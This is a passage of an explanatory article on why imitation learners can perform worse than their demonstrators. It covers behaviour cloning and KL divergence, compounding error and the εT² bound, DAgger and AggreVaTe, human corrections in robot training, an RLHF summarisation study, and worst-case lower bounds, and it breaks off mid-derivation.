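# Why imitation learners can perform worse than the demonstrators they copy

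## What imitation learning is, and what falling below the demonstrator means

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns to act from recorded examples of a demonstrator's actions. The demonstrator may be a person, a hand-written program or another model. The approach suits tasks that are easy to demonstrate and hard to score. For example, nobody has a good formula for competent driving or clear writing, but there are many recorded examples of people driving and writing, and a program can learn from them without receiving a score. Engineers have used imitation learning for self-driving cars, helicopter flight and robot grasping.

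Language models also start out as imitation learners. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning as predominantly imitation learning. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text, and in supervised fine-tuning, it learns from examples of the output its developers want.

An imitation learner often performs worse than the demonstrator it copies. For example, a car that learned from a careful driver may drift out of its lane, and a summariser that learned from human summaries may write ones that readers like less. Most of the terms needed to explain why come from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that act in steps and receive rewards.

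### States, actions, policies and the horizon

Suppose a car learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. It makes ten decisions a second. At each step, the car is in some state (its position in the lane, its speed, the camera image) and takes an action (a steering angle and a pedal pressure). Physics and other traffic then produce the next state. A policy, written π(a | s), is a rule that gives a probability for each action in each state. We model the human driver as having a policy too, so in a given state he brakes with one probability and coasts with another. The horizon, T, is the number of steps in one episode, so a ten-minute drive has T = 6,000.

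Text fits the same scheme. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the next state is the same text with that token appended. An answer of 500 tokens has T = 500. The only randomness is in the choice of tokens, because appending a given token to a given text always gives the same result. The state also contains the full history, unlike a single camera frame, which leaves out earlier events.

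### Behaviour cloning and log loss

The simplest way to imitate is behaviour cloning. The engineer records n episodes of the demonstrator, treats every pair of state and action as a training example, and fits a policy that predicts the action from the state. The usual measure of fit is the log loss, the negative log-probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's action, summed over steps and episodes:

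$$L(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)$$

If the policy gives probability 0.9 to the action the driver took, that step adds about 0.105 to the loss (with natural logarithms). A probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, and a probability of zero makes the loss infinite.

This sum includes only states that the demonstrator visited. It leaves out the states that the learner reaches when it drives by itself, and it doesn't measure whether the drive went well. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) therefore warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success when a machine acts on its own, and recommends testing the whole task as well as measuring the loss on held-out data.

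Minimising log loss is the same thing as maximum-likelihood training, and the reason is worth a line of algebra. The probability of a whole episode under a policy π is

$$P^{\pi}(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_T,a_T) = P(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The factors for the starting state and for the environment do not depend on the policy, so they become constants when we take logarithms. The policy with the lowest log loss is therefore the one under which the recorded episodes were most probable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, use this fact to treat behaviour cloning as estimating the distribution of entire episodes, which matters a good deal for how errors grow.

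For text, the environment factors all equal 1, and the log loss is the sum of −log π(next token | text so far), which is the standard training objective of a language model. Next-token training is therefore behaviour cloning with the text so far as the state. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) derives this equivalence using an older name for next-token training, "teacher forcing", which refers to giving the model the correct preceding text at each step. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues use the equivalence in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) to prove results that apply to both language models and robot policies. Current practice with agents takes the same form. In *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), behaviour cloning for a model that operates websites is supervised fine-tuning on another model's output, and by default it covers the reasoning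 text as well as the clicks and keystrokes.

### Which distance behaviour cloning minimises

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution q lies from another, p:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q generally changes its value, because the distribution written first does the averaging. Forward KL averages over the demonstrator's behaviour and reverse KL over the learner's. Write π* for the demonstrator's policy and P* for the distribution of episodes it produces. The environment factors cancel in the ratio, which leaves

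$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{KL}(P^{*}\,\|\,P^{\pi}) &= \mathbb{E}_{P^{*}}\big[\log P^{*} - \log P^{\pi}\big]\\ &= \mathbb{E}_{P^{*}}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi^{*}(a_t\mid s_t)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{P^{*}}\Big[\sum_t -\log \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]\end{aligned}$$

The first expectation on the second line depends only on the demonstrator, and the second is the expected log loss. So lowering the expected log loss lowers the forward KL by the same amount.

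Suppose a driver turns left at a junction 90% of the time and right 10%, and the learner turns each way half the time. The forward KL is 0.37 and the reverse KL is 0.51. The learner's log loss at the junction averages 0.69, but even a perfect copy would have a loss of 0.33, since nobody can predict when the driver will turn right. Only the excess, which equals the forward KL of 0.37, measures imitation error. A training loss well above zero may therefore mean that the copy is poor or only that the demonstrator is inconsistent.

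*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) and *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) use this link to sort imitation methods by the divergence each one minimises. The choice of divergence affects which policy is learned. Forward KL, for example, is mode-covering, meaning it favours a policy that gives probability to every kind of behaviour in the demonstrations.

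### The shortfall

To compare learner with demonstrator one needs a measure of success. Let r(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, for example one point for each second of safe driving, or a single point at the end for a correct answer. The expected performance of a policy is its expected total reward when it runs by itself:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{P^{\pi}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

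The shortfall is J(demonstrator) − J(learner), which is positive when the learner does worse and negative when it does better. The learner never observes r, which is used only to evaluate performance afterwards. The definition doesn't require a good demonstrator. Foster and colleagues stress that their demonstrator is an arbitrary policy, so a learner that faithfully copies a terrible driver has no shortfall.

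If the learner's action probabilities equal the demonstrator's in every state, every factor in the formula for P^π is the same for both. They then produce the same distribution of episodes, and the same expected reward whatever the reward function. This holds for any horizon. There is also a version for approximate copies. Rohatgi and colleagues consider any score between 0 and 1 for a finished text and show that the learner's expected score is at least the demonstrator's minus the Hellinger distance between their output distributions, where

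$$D_H(P,Q) = \sqrt{\sum_x\big(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\big)^2}$$

With a demonstrator who averages 0.80 and a distance of 0.05, the learner averages 0.75 or more.

So a learner can fall short of its demonstrator only if their policies differ. The difference can come from too few demonstrations, unfinished optimisation, or misspecification, in which no model in the learner's family can reproduce the demonstrator exactly. But a difference does not always lower performance. A model that writes "big" where its demonstrator would write "large" may perform just as well.

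The argument also assumes that the learner and demonstrator choose their actions from the same state. If the driver brakes because he hears a siren and the recording has no sound, no policy based on the recording can match him. This problem is the knowledge gap discussed below.

### "Cannot exceed" and "falls below"

The literature also contains a weaker complaint about imitation. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) concludes that imitation methods are typically unable to outperform the demonstrator. This limit applies even to a perfect copy, which matches the demonstrator and needs something more to do better, so it doesn't explain why a learner would do worse. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) still treats outperforming the demonstrator as a separate challenge. Its method rewards the learner for exploring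 unfamiliar states, which works to the extent that seeking novelty also advances the real task.

With several demonstrators, the result also depends on which of them the learner is compared with. Suppose ten drivers contribute equal numbers of recordings, nine of them complete a route 95% of the time, and the tenth completes it 45% of the time. A learner that reproduces the pool exactly completes the route 90% of the time, so it is worse than nine of its ten demonstrators despite copying without error. It matches the pool's average, which is below the best demonstrator unless all are equal. *Transcendence* (2024) makes a similar point about generative models: one that reproduces the mixture of its experts cannot beat the best of them, though sampling that favours the most probable actions sometimes can. Here, "falling below the demonstrator" means performing worse than the policy that produced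 the data, which for a pool is the average.

### A case from language models

The best-known measurement of such a shortfall in a language model comes from OpenAI. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summaries, marked "TL;DR". After filtering, 123,169 posts remained, each with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens. The researchers fine-tuned models of several sizes to predict these summaries, which is behaviour cloning with the post's writer as demonstrator.

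They then trained other models on human judgement. Paid labellers compared pairs of summaries, and a reward model learned to predict which one they would prefer. The summariser was then trained by reinforcement learning to write summaries that the reward model predicted labellers would prefer, with a penalty to keep it from moving too far from the supervised model it started from.

In the test, labellers chose between a model's summary and the one the post's author had written. A policy identical to the authors' would win 50% of the time. The smaller feedback-trained model, with 1.3 billion parameters, won 61%. A supervised model ten times its size won 43%, seven percentage points below the 50% expected from matching the authors.

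Labellers also rated summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave the top overall rating to 20% of the summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, 23% of the demonstrators' summaries and 45% of those from the feedback-trained model of the same size. The supervised model trailed the demonstrators by only three percentage points, but the direct comparison also favoured the demonstrators.

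One of the paper's examples shows the kind of summaries labellers compared. A young man writes that he is about to go on his first ever date, at the beach, and asks for tips. The supervised model's summary mentions a date with a girl he met a few days ago but leaves out that it is his first, which the feedback-trained model's summary includes. Feedback training improved summaries most in how well they covered a post's important content.

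The feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, which tend to cover more. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that length accounts for about a third of the gap between feedback and supervised training at 6.7 billion parameters. After they controlled for length, evaluators preferred the feedback-trained models' summaries to the human-written ones roughly five percentage points less often, which left the 6.7-billion-parameter model at about 65%.

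The experiment also lacks a useful control, a supervised model trained on excellent summaries written by the labellers. The labellers spent thousands of hours on comparisons, and the researchers could not afford to have them spend as long writing summaries. Some of the difference between 43% and 61% may therefore come from better data rather than the change of method. The comparison of 43% with 50% doesn't have this problem, because it compares a model's summaries with the kind it learned from. If anything, it overstates how well the imitator does, because the researchers took the most probable token at every step, which they had found gave better summaries than ordinary sampling.

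Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) later reproduced part of this result in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They rebuilt the pipeline with openly available models and again found that larger models wrote better summaries after training on feedback, although they used GPT-3.5 as the judge instead of a panel of people.

The same 2020 paper shows that imitators don't always score below their demonstrators. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, labellers gave the reference summaries an average of 5.54 out of 7. A supervised OpenAI model trained on those references scored slightly lower, at 5.4, but T5, a supervised model from Google, scored 5.92. The references were weak summaries. They were "highlights" from the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline, and some contained facts that were not in the article. Whether an imitator scores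 above or below its demonstrators depends partly on how good they were at the task being judged.

Stiennon and colleagues name three causes for the gap between maximising likelihood and producing good text. First, the likelihood objective does not distinguish serious errors, such as inventing a fact, from trivial ones, such as choosing the wrong synonym. Second, it rewards the model for giving probability to all human demonstrations, including the poor ones. Third, the text the model generates differs from the human text it trained on. Their list does not include cases where the demonstrator knew something the model did not.

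Three mechanisms explain most of what is known about the shortfall. The first is compounding error, in which an early mistake leads the learner into states that no demonstration covered, where further mistakes are more likely. The second is mode-covering. Maximum-likelihood training spreads probability over everything the demonstrators did, and a model that cannot represent all of it exactly may also give probability to behaviour that none of them showed. The third is the knowledge gap. When a demonstrator acts on information the model lacks, the model learns to make the same confident statements without the information that supports them.

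## How small errors compound, and what DAgger does about it

A car trained on recordings of a driver who keeps to the middle of the lane has no examples of driving at the lane's edge. Once a small error takes it there, its steering is close to guesswork, and the next error can carry it further out.

Supervised learning usually assumes that inputs will have the same distribution in use as in training. Imitation breaks that assumption because a policy's actions influence which states come next. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting bound on the learner's loss grows with the square of the horizon.

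### The quadratic bound

Let ε be the learner's error rate on the demonstrator's states, meaning the probability that it picks a different action from the demonstrator in a state drawn at random from the demonstrator's episodes. An engineer can estimate ε from recordings kept out of training. If the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1, the shortfall obeys

$$J(\pi^{*}) - J(\pi) \le \varepsilon T^2$$

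The derivation is short when the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state. Imagine that the learner and the demonstrator start the same episode side by side, in identical traffic. Until the learner's first mistake, the two are in the same state and the learner has lost nothing. Write ε_t for the learner's error rate on the states the demonstrator occupies at step t, so that the average of ε_1, …, ε_T is ε. The first mistake can fall at step t only if the learner errs in the state the demonstrator occupies at that moment, which has probability at most ε_t. From then on T − t + 1 steps remain, and each can cost at most one point. Adding up over every time at which the first mistake could happen gives

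$$J(\pi^{*}) - J(\pi) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t = \varepsilon T^2$$

The last inequality is loose if mistakes are equally likely at every step, because the middle sum is then εT(T+1)/2, roughly half the bound. But the learner reaches the bound if all its errors fall on the first step, so that ε_1 = εT, and an error there forfeits the whole episode. It then loses T points with probability εT, for an expected loss of exactly εT². Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) therefore call the bound tight in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, meaning that nobody can improve it knowing only ε and T.

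Behaviour cloning usually minimises log loss rather than the error rate, but the bound still applies. A policy that gives probability p to the demonstrator's action errs with probability 1 − p, which is at most −log p. So ε is at most the average log loss per step, and a low log loss guarantees a low error rate.

### When the first mistake ruins the rest

Take a road with a ditch beside it. Every step on the road earns a point, the first mistake puts the car in the ditch, and it cannot get out. The probability of a mistake is ε = 0.01 at each step on the road. The car stays on the road for t steps in a row with probability 0.99^t, so the expected number of lost steps is

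$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-0.99^{t}\big)$$

On a more forgiving road, each mistake would cost only the step on which it happened, and the expected loss would be εT.

| Steps (T) | Expected loss, forgiving road | Expected loss, ditch | Bound εT² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 | 10,000 |

Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the loss on the forgiving road by ten and the loss beside the ditch by seventy. By 1,000 steps, the loss beside the ditch is growing more slowly, because the car is almost always in the ditch well before the end and cannot lose more than 1,000 points. The growth is therefore quadratic only while εT is small, which is also the range where people would want a car to operate.

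When errors compound, long tasks require a very low error rate. The ten-minute drive described earlier has 6,000 steps. To spend no more than 1% of them in the ditch, the learner can make only about one mistake in 300,000 decisions, or one in eight hours of driving. On the forgiving road, one mistake in 100 decisions would be acceptable.

Ross and colleagues also report an example that Kääriäinen gave in 2006, which is closer to writing text. A learner predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. In training it receives the correct previous item and errs with probability ε. In use it receives its own previous prediction, and its expected number of mistakes over T items is

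$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac{1}{2}$$

With ε = 0.01, the formula gives 0.52 mistakes in 10 items and 29 in 100. The same formula applies if each slip makes all later answers wrong until the next slip makes them right again. Because slips can cancel, the share of wrong items levels off at a half instead of approaching one.

These examples show how large the loss can be when only the error rate is known. Foster and colleagues later identified conditions under which behaviour cloning with log loss avoids the quadratic growth.

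### Recoverability

The ditch and the forgiving road have the same ε. They differ in how much a wrong action costs if somebody competent takes the wheel immediately afterwards, and recoverability measures this cost. Let Q*_t(s, a) be the expected total reward from step t onwards if the car takes action a in state s and the demonstrator drives from then on. Recoverability, u, is the smallest number for which

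$$Q^{*}_t(s,\pi^{*}(s)) - Q^{*}_t(s,a) \le u$$

holds for every action, every step and every state that the learner can reach at that step. A small u means a forgiving task. Beside the ditch u equals T, because a mistake on the first step costs the entire episode. If a human can bring a drifting car back to the middle of the lane within two seconds, u is at most 20 points at ten decisions a second, however long the drive.

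Ross and colleagues use u to prove a different bound:

$$J(\pi^{*}) - J(\pi) \le u\,T\,\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$$

Here ε_own is the learner's error rate on the states the learner reaches. The proof replaces the demonstrator with the learner one step at a time. Let J_t be the expected reward when the learner drives the first t steps and the demonstrator drives the rest. Then J_0 is the demonstrator's performance, J_T is the learner's, and the shortfall is the sum of the differences J_{t−1} − J_t. The two policies in each difference differ only in who acts at step t. The learner has driven up to that point in both cases, so the car is in one of the learner's own states. Replacing the demonstrator there loses nothing if both would take the same action, and at most u otherwise. Each difference is therefore at most u times the learner's error rate at that step, and summing over all T steps gives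 the bound.

The switch from ε to ε_own matters as much as u does. Suppose a gravel shoulder replaces the ditch. A human with a wheel on the gravel steers back at once, and each wrong action loses only one point, so u = 1. But the recordings contain no gravel, and the cloned car, in this example, always drives straight on once it gets there. It still errs on only 1% of the demonstrator's states, but over 100 steps it loses 37 points, as many as it did beside the ditch. Its error rate on its own states is 37%, so uTε_own = 1 × 100 × 0.37 = 37. The human could have recovered from all those positions, but the car had no examples of recovering. If its error rate on the gravel had also been 1%, it would have lost one point.

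When a task lets a learner recover from its mistakes, the learner needs a low error rate in the states it reaches by itself. But nobody knows which states those are until the learner has run, and retraining changes them.

### The algorithm

The 2010 paper already proposed two remedies. Forward training fits a separate policy for each step, in order, so that the policy for step 50 learns from the states the first 49 policies lead to. The ten-minute drive would need 6,000 policies. The other method, SMILe, gradually replaces the demonstrator with a random mixture of learned policies, some of which are worse than others.

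Ross and colleagues published DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, in 2011. The method produces a single ordinary policy.

1. Record the demonstrator doing the task, and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Run the current policy and save every state it reaches.
3. For each saved state, have the demonstrator supply the action they would take there.
4. Add these pairs of state and action to all the earlier data.
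5. Retrain the policy on the whole collection and return to step 2.
6. After the last round, keep whichever policy did best in validation.

The car in the gravel example would run onto the shoulder during step 2. In step 3 the human would label those frames "steer left", pairing states the learner reached with the demonstrator's actions. The next policy would then have examples of getting back on the road.

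In step 2, the demonstrator can optionally take a share of the actions while the learner takes the rest. Early policies make many mistakes and may visit states that later policies never reach, and the demonstrator's help keeps those states from filling the dataset. The demonstrator's share has to shrink over the rounds so that its average tends to zero.

### The no-regret argument

Retraining on past mistakes is sensible, but each new policy might fail in new ways, so the process might never settle. To rule this out, Ross and colleagues treat the rounds of retraining as a problem in online learning, the study of algorithms that must commit to a choice before they learn how it will be scored.

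In round i the algorithm commits to a policy π_i. It then receives a loss function ℓ_i, where ℓ_i(π) is the loss of policy π averaged over the states that π_i visits. Any policy can receive a score on those states, including one that would never reach them. After N rounds the average regret is

$$\gamma_N = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i) - \min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)$$

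The first term is the average loss of the policies the algorithm chose. The second, written ε_N, is the average loss of the single best policy in hindsight. An algorithm is "no-regret" if γ_N tends to zero as the number of rounds grows, even when the loss functions change adversarially. Retraining on all the data so far is called Follow-the-Leader, and it is no-regret when the losses are strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point.

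Since ℓ_i(π_i) is the loss of π_i on its own states, the average own-state loss over the N policies is ε_N + γ_N, and at least one policy must do no worse than this average. If the loss is always at least the rate of disagreement with the demonstrator, that policy has ε_own ≤ ε_N + γ_N, and we can substitute this limit into the recoverability bound. After on the order of uT rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, some policy in the sequence has a shortfall of at most uTε_N plus a constant.

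That result assumes unlimited data in each round. With a fixed number of episodes per round, the guarantee holds with high probability after on the order of u²T² rounds, though the researchers expect a finer analysis to lower that number.

The theorem assumes strong convexity, which holds for linear models with suitable losses, such as those in the 2011 experiments, but not for deep networks. For modern robot policies, it therefore explains why DAgger might work but doesn't guarantee that it will. The bound is also useful only if ε_N is small, which requires a single policy to agree with the demonstrator across the states from every round, including those the early policies reached through their mistakes. If the policy class is misspecified, there may be no such policy, and ε_N can then be much larger than the error rate on the demonstrator's own states. Finally, the theorem guarantees only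 that at least one policy in the sequence is good, so the last step of the algorithm selects a policy by validation instead of taking the newest.

### Three experiments

Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task, each time against behaviour cloning.

In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person supplied the steering labels with a joystick. The policy was a linear function of the colours in a 25-by-19-pixel image and updated the steering five times a second. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere, but falls are fairly easy to recover from because the game puts the kart back in the middle of the track. Each round added one lap of data, about 1,000 labelled images. Cloning did not improve as the person drove more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and did not show how to recover from the learner's mistakes. The DAgger policy almost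 never fell off after five rounds and never fell off after 15. SMILe's policy still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

For Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, which let it simulate the exact consequences of each move. The policy's only inputs were features of the screen and its own recent actions. Performance was the distance Mario covered before he died, ran out of time or finished the stage. Each stage was about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

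Cloning stagnated again because the planner always jumped while Mario was still well away from an obstacle, so the recordings never showed him standing right against one. The cloned policy ran him into obstacles and left him there. DAgger's later rounds included labels for this situation, and its policy learned to get him over the obstacles.

Policies trained with the simplest form of DAgger covered an average of 2,980 units per stage, compared with 3,030 when the planner's share of the actions halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that the early rounds of the simple version collected many frames of Mario stuck in the same place, while in the other version the planner's occasional moves freed him, which made the data more varied. On average, both versions left more than a quarter of the stage uncovered. Compounding errors may not be the only reason, since the planner used information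 that the policy lacked.

The handwriting task used about 6,600 words, and the program read each one letter by letter from left to right. It received the image of the current letter and its own guess for the previous letter. A program that judged every letter separately got 82% right. Accuracy rose to 83.6% when the program also used the previous letter and was trained with the correct one supplied, which is equivalent to behaviour cloning. DAgger reached 85.5%.

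This gain is small compared with those in the games because mistakes hardly compound in reading. The input has 128 pixels for the current letter and 26 features for the previous guess, and only those 26 features depend on what the program did before. A wrong guess doesn't change the next image, so the program gets new and mostly reliable evidence at every step. The dataset also needs no extra labeling, because it already contains the correct letter, which doesn't depend on earlier guesses.

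The experiments support the claim that training on states the learner itself reaches helps most where its actions change what it sees next. But they did not vary the horizon T, so they do not test whether cloning's losses grow with T².

### What DAgger requires, and where it fails

DAgger needs a demonstrator to answer new queries in every round, whereas behaviour cloning can use old recordings. A planning program can answer thousands of queries, but a person has to watch footage of a car that the learner is driving badly and name a steering angle without feeling the car respond. Competent drivers rarely get into many of these states, so a person's answers may be poor, although the theory treats them as correct by definition. DAgger also requires running the unfinished policy, which is harmless in a game but dangerous on a road.

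When u is of order T, uTε_N becomes T²ε_N, so the guarantee offers no improvement in how the loss grows. Labels collected in the ditch are useless because no action gets the car out, but more labels near the edge might still make the first mistake rarer.

Another weakness of DAgger is that it counts all disagreements equally. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) illustrates this with a road along a cliff. Suppose one policy stays on the road for 100 steps and differs harmlessly from the driver it copies on five of them. Another goes over the edge on the first step. For the remaining 99 steps, the driver can only answer "straight on" when asked what to do, and the policy agrees every time. The second policy has only one disagreement, so it scores better than the first on DAgger's training criterion.

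Their remedy, AggreVaTe, attaches a cost to each action. It runs the learner up to a randomly chosen step, tries an action there, gives control to the demonstrator until the end of the episode and records the total cost of what follows. The learner then trains to choose actions from which the demonstrator could finish at low cost. Going over the cliff now carries a very high cost, while a harmless difference from the demonstrator carries almost none. Unlike plain imitation, AggreVaTe requires someone to measure or estimate the cost of the task.

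AggreVaTe can also fail when the demonstrator is far more skilled than any policy the learner can represent. Ross and Bagnell describe two routes to the same goal: a short road with cliffs on both sides, which the demonstrator drives safely, and a longer road without cliffs. The short road has a lower cost for the demonstrator, so the learner chooses it. If no policy the learner can represent can stay on that road, it eventually falls, even though it could have driven the longer road safely.

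### Human corrections on real robots

Robotics researchers often use a human-gated version of DAgger. An operator watches the robot, takes the controls when it is about to fail, and either finishes the step or corrects the error. The operator's actions during the takeover become new training data. This is easier than labelling footage, and it limits the damage the robot can do. It also means the operator labels only the states in which they chose to step in.

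*Recova* (2026) reports that DAgger training raised mean success from 23.8% to 77.5% on tasks such as stacking rings, packing pencils and handling mahjong tiles. When the robot was learning to draw a mahjong tile, a person took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of corrections from the effect of having more data. That would require knowing how much extra demonstrations would have helped.

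Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections*, tested both demonstrations and corrections on a two-armed robot that folds clothes. With ordinary demonstrations, success rose from 34% at 30 hours to 84% at 120 hours, but was 82% at 160 hours. In a separate test, three rounds of corrections raised a policy's success rate from 58% to 74%, 82% and then 93%. They conclude that the remaining failures happen in states that only the policy reaches, and that more demonstrations cannot supply those states. This is what the theory would predict, but the evidence for a plateau is a single step from 120 to 160 hours. The corrected policy also started from a different model, so the two curves can't be compared directly.

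Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*. Their robot has two hands with 20 joints each and is trained to pick up a marker pen, pass it between hands, turn it, uncap it and write with it. They began with 200 demonstrations per task, then added either 50 or 100 corrections or the same number of further demonstrations. Each time, they retrained from the same public model for the same number of updates. On all four tasks that allowed a takeover, corrections gave a higher success rate than further demonstrations, whether they added 50 or 100. The success rate for passing the marker rose from 10% to 65% with 50 corrections and to 70% with 100.

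This result has two caveats. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the difference between 65% and 70% is a single trial. The comparison also uses equal numbers of episodes, but corrections take more labour than demonstrations because someone has to watch the robot until it goes wrong. Zhu and colleagues estimate 3.9 worker-hours for 100 corrections and 2.0 for 100 demonstrations, so the same labour could produce nearly twice as many demonstrations.

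Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, trained a two-armed robot to hang a shirt, comparing corrections with further demonstrations using the same number of frames of human-collected data. Corrections again worked better. The researchers also compared two kinds of correction. Usually, the operator continues the task from wherever the robot got into trouble. In their version, the operator first backs the robot out to a familiar position, such as the hanger held clear of the collar, and then does the step properly. This worked better still, and it also beat ordinary corrections on two other real tasks, sealing a container and packing a takeaway box.

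Their explanation is again recoverability. The robot can try again from many positions, but the shirt is properly on the hanger in only a few, so backing out requires less precision and takes less data to learn. If each attempt succeeds 60% of the time and the robot can always back out of a failure, it succeeds within three attempts 94% of the time. Ordinary demonstrations seldom show recoveries. Hu and colleagues examined a 1% sample of DROID, a large public collection of robot demonstrations, and found a recovery in only 3.68% of episodes.

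They also ended each episode as soon as the operator had finished a correction. If the robot had continued, it would have started the next part of the task from a state the operator had partly created. In simulation, stopping early gave better results for the same amount of data. This follows DAgger's reasoning that the examples should come from states the policy reaches when it acts alone.

The final policy hung the shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials after training on five hours of data. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75% on a similar task with 5,345 demonstrations, which Hu and colleagues estimate at 89 hours. The robots and models differed, so this comparison is weaker evidence about corrections than the matched one.

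Corrections also have practical limits. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025), which uses corrections to train a second policy that adjusts the output of the first, recommends collecting them only once the base policy succeeds at least 10% to 20% of the time. With robot hands, the takeover can spoil the data. If the operator's fingers are in a different pose from the robot's, the robot's hand jumps when control changes over, and the first recorded movements show the operator matching the pose instead of fixing the mistake. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues rewind the robot to a moment before the failure, let the operator match its pose, and blend the policy's commands with the operator's over two seconds. They could not do this when the task was turning the marker in one hand, because the robot can return its joints to an earlier position but cannot put the marker back between its fingers.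 That task therefore got no corrections, and imitation alone reached a 50% success rate.

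## When compounding can be avoided and when it cannot

The εT² bound gives the most that a learner with error rate ε can lose, but a sensible algorithm may not produce a learner that loses that much. Ross and Bagnell proved the bound tight using a small environment and a policy that errs there at a fixed rate. However, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) noted in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that behaviour cloning has no shortfall in that environment after a single demonstration. A proof that compounding is unavoidable has to cover every algorithm, including those that query the demonstrator.

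### A quadratic loss that queries cannot remove

Rajaraman and colleagues proved such a result for environments with a finite number of states, S. The demonstrator may behave differently at every step, so an action recorded in one state at step 10 reveals nothing about other states, or about the same state at step 11. For any algorithm that learns from n demonstrations, there is an environment in which the expected shortfall is at least of the order of

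$$\frac{S\,T^2}{n}$$

Rare states cause this loss. A state that occurs at a given step in about one episode in n has a 37% chance of being absent from n demonstrations, and the learner can then only guess what to do there. With about S such states at every step, the learner reaches an unfamiliar one with a probability of order ST/n per episode. In the worst environment, a wrong guess loses the reward for the rest of the episode, which is up to T points. Multiplying this loss by the probability of reaching an unfamiliar state gives an expected loss of order ST²/n.

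The result holds even if the demonstrator is deterministic and the learner can act for n episodes and ask the demonstrator what to do in every state it reaches, as in DAgger. The learner still cannot ask about a state it has never reached. Behaviour cloning already achieves the bound up to a constant factor, so DAgger cannot improve on it by more than that factor in the worst case, which includes mistakes from which nobody can recover. When the recoverability u is small, queries reduce the growth from T² to uT.

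A learner that knows how each action changes the state, for example from an accurate simulator, can also do better. Rajaraman and colleagues designed an algorithm for this case, MIMIC-MD, which copies the demonstrator in states that appear in the data and uses the known dynamics to choose actions elsewhere. When the demonstrator is deterministic, the algorithm's shortfall is at most of order ST^1.5/n. They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall below order ST/n.

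### Counting episodes that contain a mistake

Most learners in use share parameters across steps. A driving network applies the same weights at step 10 and at step 5,000, and a language model uses the same weights for every token. Foster and colleagues showed that this sharing can remove the quadratic growth. Their result requires a deterministic demonstrator and a family of policies that contains the demonstrator's own.

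Counting episodes instead of actions gives a bound on the learner's shortfall. Let d be the probability that the learner departs from the demonstrator at least once in an episode. If the total reward for an episode lies between 0 and R, the learner loses nothing in an episode without a departure and at most R in any other. Its average shortfall per episode is therefore at most Rd.

The next step is to bound d. Suppose every policy in the family is deterministic and the learner picks one that agrees with all n demonstrations. A policy that departs from the demonstrator in a share d of episodes has probability (1 − d)^n of agreeing with all of them, which is at most e^(−dn). If the family contains |Π| policies, the probability that any policy this bad fits the data is at most |Π|e^(−dn). Setting that probability to δ gives

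$$d \le \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. The horizon T does not appear. A longer episode has more steps at which a bad policy can depart from the demonstrator, but a single departure in a recorded episode is enough to rule that policy out.

With a million policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, d is at most 0.018, so over 100 steps worth up to one point each, the shortfall is at most 1.8 points. The εT² bound can be far weaker. If the learner errs at every step of the few episodes where it errs at all, ε is also 0.018 and εT² is about 180, more than the 100 points available. The older bound allows for the same number of errors being spread over many episodes and ruining each one. But a policy that erred in that many episodes would almost certainly have disagreed with some of the demonstrations.

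Log loss extends the argument to policies that give probabilities. The inequality 1 − p ≤ −log p, used earlier for single actions, also holds when p is the probability of matching the demonstrator throughout an episode:

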